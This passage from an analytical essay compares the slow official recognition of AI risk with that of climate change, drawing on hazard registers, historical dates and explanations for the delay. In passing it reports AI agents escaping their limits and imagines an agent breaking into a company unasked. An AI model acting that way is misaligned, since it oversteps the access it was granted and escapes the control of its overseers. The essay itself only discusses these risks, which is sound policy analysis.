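The experts left out chains of hazards, complex human activities that cannot be reduced to one or a few hazards, and the underlying drivers of disasters. Their example of a driver was climate change, which has no entry, although several of its effects do, including heatwaves, rising seas, coral bleaching and the loss of permafrost. So a missing entry does not mean that they considered something safe, and this applies to AI as much as to climate change.

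AI would fit the criteria unevenly. A failure of an AI system that runs a power grid has a place and a duration. Gradual disempowerment has neither, and few measures could be taken after a takeover. But if AI counts as a driver of hazards, its effects should be on the list, as those of climate change are, and only some of them are. UNDRR and the International Science Council list seven cyber hazards, including malware, social engineering (tricking people into giving away access) and cyberbullying, and most are things that one person does to another. The 2021 version had entries for misconfigured software and for outages, but the revision reorganised these into new categories such as denial-of-service and supply chain attacks. An AI agent that breaks into a company without being asked is neither malware nor a human attacker, and it fits the revised list less well than the old one.

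### How long climate change took

The world was also slow to recognise climate change as a hazard. The Swedish chemist Svante Arrhenius calculated in 1896 that doubling the carbon dioxide in the air would warm the planet by 5 or 6°C, and governments set up the IPCC 92 years later, in 1988. Judged by these dates, recognition of AI was somewhat faster, since 72 years passed between Turing's talk in 1951 and the Bletchley summit in 2023.

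The comparison depends heavily on which dates one picks. Counting from Butler's letter, AI took 160 years, and counting from Good's paper it took 58. Arrhenius, moreover, was not warning anyone. He was trying to explain the ice ages, thought a doubling would take a very long time, and looked forward to milder weather in Sweden. It is more useful to compare the order in which things happened:

| Step | Climate change | AI |
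|---|---|---|
| A scientist describes the effect | 1896: Arrhenius | 1951: Turing |
| Government advisers consider it | 1965: President Johnson's science advisers warn of a changing climate | 2016: the White House report advises little change to policy |
| Researchers measure a steady trend | 1958: Charles Keeling begins recording carbon dioxide in Hawaii | 2025: METR publishes a trend in the length of tasks AI can complete |
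| Governments act together | 1988: the IPCC | 2023: the Bletchley summit |
| A worldwide treaty | 1992: the UN climate convention | None on the most advanced AI |

Keeling had been measuring atmospheric carbon dioxide for thirty years when governments founded the IPCC. Governments met about AI before they had good measurements, though these are now accumulating quickly. Narayan cited tests by the AI Security Institute in which the length of cyber tasks that leading models could reliably complete had doubled every five months since late 2024, a rate of about fivefold a year.

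Carbon dioxide levels and the length of hacking tasks AI can complete are not measures of harm. Carbon dioxide at today's concentrations does not hurt anyone who breathes it, but physicists can estimate how much warming a given amount will cause. Nobody can similarly estimate the chance of losing control of AI from task length. Until someone can, a government that sees AI's abilities rising steeply will have to rely on judgement about what the rise means.

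### What "late" means

Recognition was late if measured from the first warning. But many early warnings about technology turn out to be wrong, and a government that acted on all of them would waste much effort. In his article, Joy was as worried about nanotechnology as about robots.

One could instead measure the delay from when the technology became capable enough to matter. If that was when ChatGPT was released, governments responded quickly, since the Bletchley summit came eleven months later. Measured from 2012, when neural networks began to win image-recognition contests by wide margins, the response took eleven years.

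For anyone who wants to prevent harm, the relevant question is whether enough time remains to prepare. If governments recognise a hazard in year *R*, preparation takes *P* years and the danger arrives in year *D*, then recognition is late when

R + P > D

Calling the recognition late in this sense assumes a forecast of when the danger will arrive. Suppose that reliable ways of controlling very capable AI take 15 years to develop from 2023, and so are ready in 2038. Governments then recognised the danger eight years too late if it arrives in 2030, but with 22 years to spare if it arrives in 2060. Someone who expects superintelligence within a few years will think recognition came far too late, while Narayanan and Kapoor, who expect change to take decades, can think it came in good time or even too early.

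Ozone depletion is a rare case in which people can date the events. Governments acted soon enough to avoid the worst damage but too late to prevent the ozone hole.

### No capable systems and no disaster

The simplest explanation for the delay is that there was nothing to regulate. In November 1951, a few months after Turing's broadcast, Dietrich Prinz got a Manchester computer to solve chess problems, but only ones where checkmate was two moves away. A minister who had read Turing's talk could have done little except fund research on a problem nobody knew how to start solving. This explanation fits well with the first fifty years of delay and the sudden change after ChatGPT.

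People sometimes act on dangers that do not exist yet, so the absence of dangerous AI can't fully explain why the hazard was recognised so late. Scientists persuaded funders and UN advisers to take mirror bacteria seriously within about a year, although nobody can make them. In 1998 NASA set out to find most of the large asteroids that pass near the Earth, without knowing of any on course to hit it. But in both cases the mechanism was familiar, because craters show what asteroids do and ordinary bacteria show that microbes can spread. Turing and Good could not point to any machine that had done, on a small scale, what they warned about.

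A related explanation is that no disaster had forced people to confront the hazard. The British register strongly supports this, because so many of its changes follow events. According to the UK government's guide, COVID-19 reshaped the pandemic scenario, the CrowdStrike outage led to the entry on digital failure, and the 2025 blackout in Spain and Portugal informed the entry on power cuts. Ministers began to talk about legislating for loss of control only after AI agents had escaped their limits. Those incidents did little damage, so a demonstration of the hazard was evidently enough to prompt this discussion.

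But the Bletchley summit came before any such incident. The register also includes a nuclear war between other countries caused by miscalculation, which has never happened. Governments can therefore plan for an unprecedented event if they can picture it clearly. Films helped people picture killer robots, but may also have made the risk harder to take seriously.

### Habits of institutions and researchers

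Organisations that list hazards began with floods, storms and earthquakes, and their staff know most about those. Of the 282 hazards in the preliminary UN list, 53 concern weather and water. UNDRR and the International Science Council name eight people on the team for technological hazards, who came from the UN Environment Programme, the World Health Organization, the UN telecommunications agency, the Green Climate Fund and an Italian engineering company. None represented an organisation that specialises in AI safety. Such a team will naturally think of tunnels, tailings dams and medical waste before AI agents.

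This explains the UN list better than it explains the others. The British register has covered terrorism and cyber attacks for years, so the distinction between natural and technological hazards cannot have kept AI out. The distinction between events and processes matters more there, and has also kept climate change off the list of acute risks. Institutional habits do not explain the World Economic Forum's survey, because its respondents could rank AI as highly as they liked.

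Disappointment with AI may explain some of the disbelief. In 1965 Herbert Simon, a pioneer of the field, predicted that within twenty years machines would be able to do any work a man could do. In 1973 the mathematician James Lighthill reported to a British research council that the field had delivered far less than its founders had promised, and funding in Britain shrank. Another boom collapsed in the late 1980s. Researchers learned to promise less, and many found talk of superintelligence embarrassing. As recently as 2015 Andrew Ng, a leading AI scientist, compared fear of killer robots to worrying about overpopulation on Mars.

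The record of failed predictions is a good explanation for the long silence between Good and Joy and for the White House's lack of interest in 2016, but not for the lack of alarm in the 1960s, when confidence was at its height. If Simon was right, Good's machine was perhaps a generation away, and the field's leaders should have been alarmed, but most were enthusiastic. They must have been assuming something else, perhaps, like Samuel, that a machine can only do what its programmer intends. That was easier to believe when programmers wrote every instruction by hand than it is now that developers train systems they only partly understand.

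### Publicity and a small movement

Sceptics ask why governments began to pay attention at all in 2023, and answer that companies and campaigners had learned how to get it. A company that calls its product dangerously powerful is also advertising its power. The heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic all signed the extinction statement. In the same month, OpenAI's head, Sam Altman, suggested to the US Senate that the government should license the most capable models, a rule that established companies could meet more easily than new ones. Politico reported that October that a network backed by Open Philanthropy, a large funder of work on AI risk, was paying for AI advisers in Congress. When campaigners called for a pause in AI development that spring, the computer scientist Timnit Gebru, the linguist Emily Bender and two colleagues replied that imaginary future dangers were distracting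 people from harm that companies were already doing, such as exploiting workers and copying without permission.

Money and organisation probably explain why the Bletchley summit concentrated on catastrophic risks from the most advanced models and gave less time to bias or working conditions. They also help explain the timing, since ideas that had circulated among a few hundred people for twenty years suddenly had well-funded advocates close to government.

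Commercial motives do not explain where the warnings about AI came from. Turing, Wiener and Good had no products to sell, and Hinton gave up a job at Google to speak about the risks. In 2024 OpenAI, Google and Meta also opposed a California bill that would have made developers responsible for preventing catastrophic harm, which is odd if they wanted the public to dwell on such harm. They may have wanted the reputation that alarm brings without the legal obligations, so their opposition does not refute the sceptics, but it does show that alarm is not always good for business.

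The lists also suggest that publicity did not drive official recognition, since they largely did not change soon after the headlines did. The UN's steering group began its revision in August 2023, between the extinction statement and the Bletchley summit, and more than 300 authors and reviewers worked on it until 2025 without adding AI. The World Economic Forum's respondents have barely changed where they rank AI among risks for the next two years. In Britain, where the campaign had most success, a specialist department added loss of control to its register, but the wider government took it up only after AI agents had escaped.
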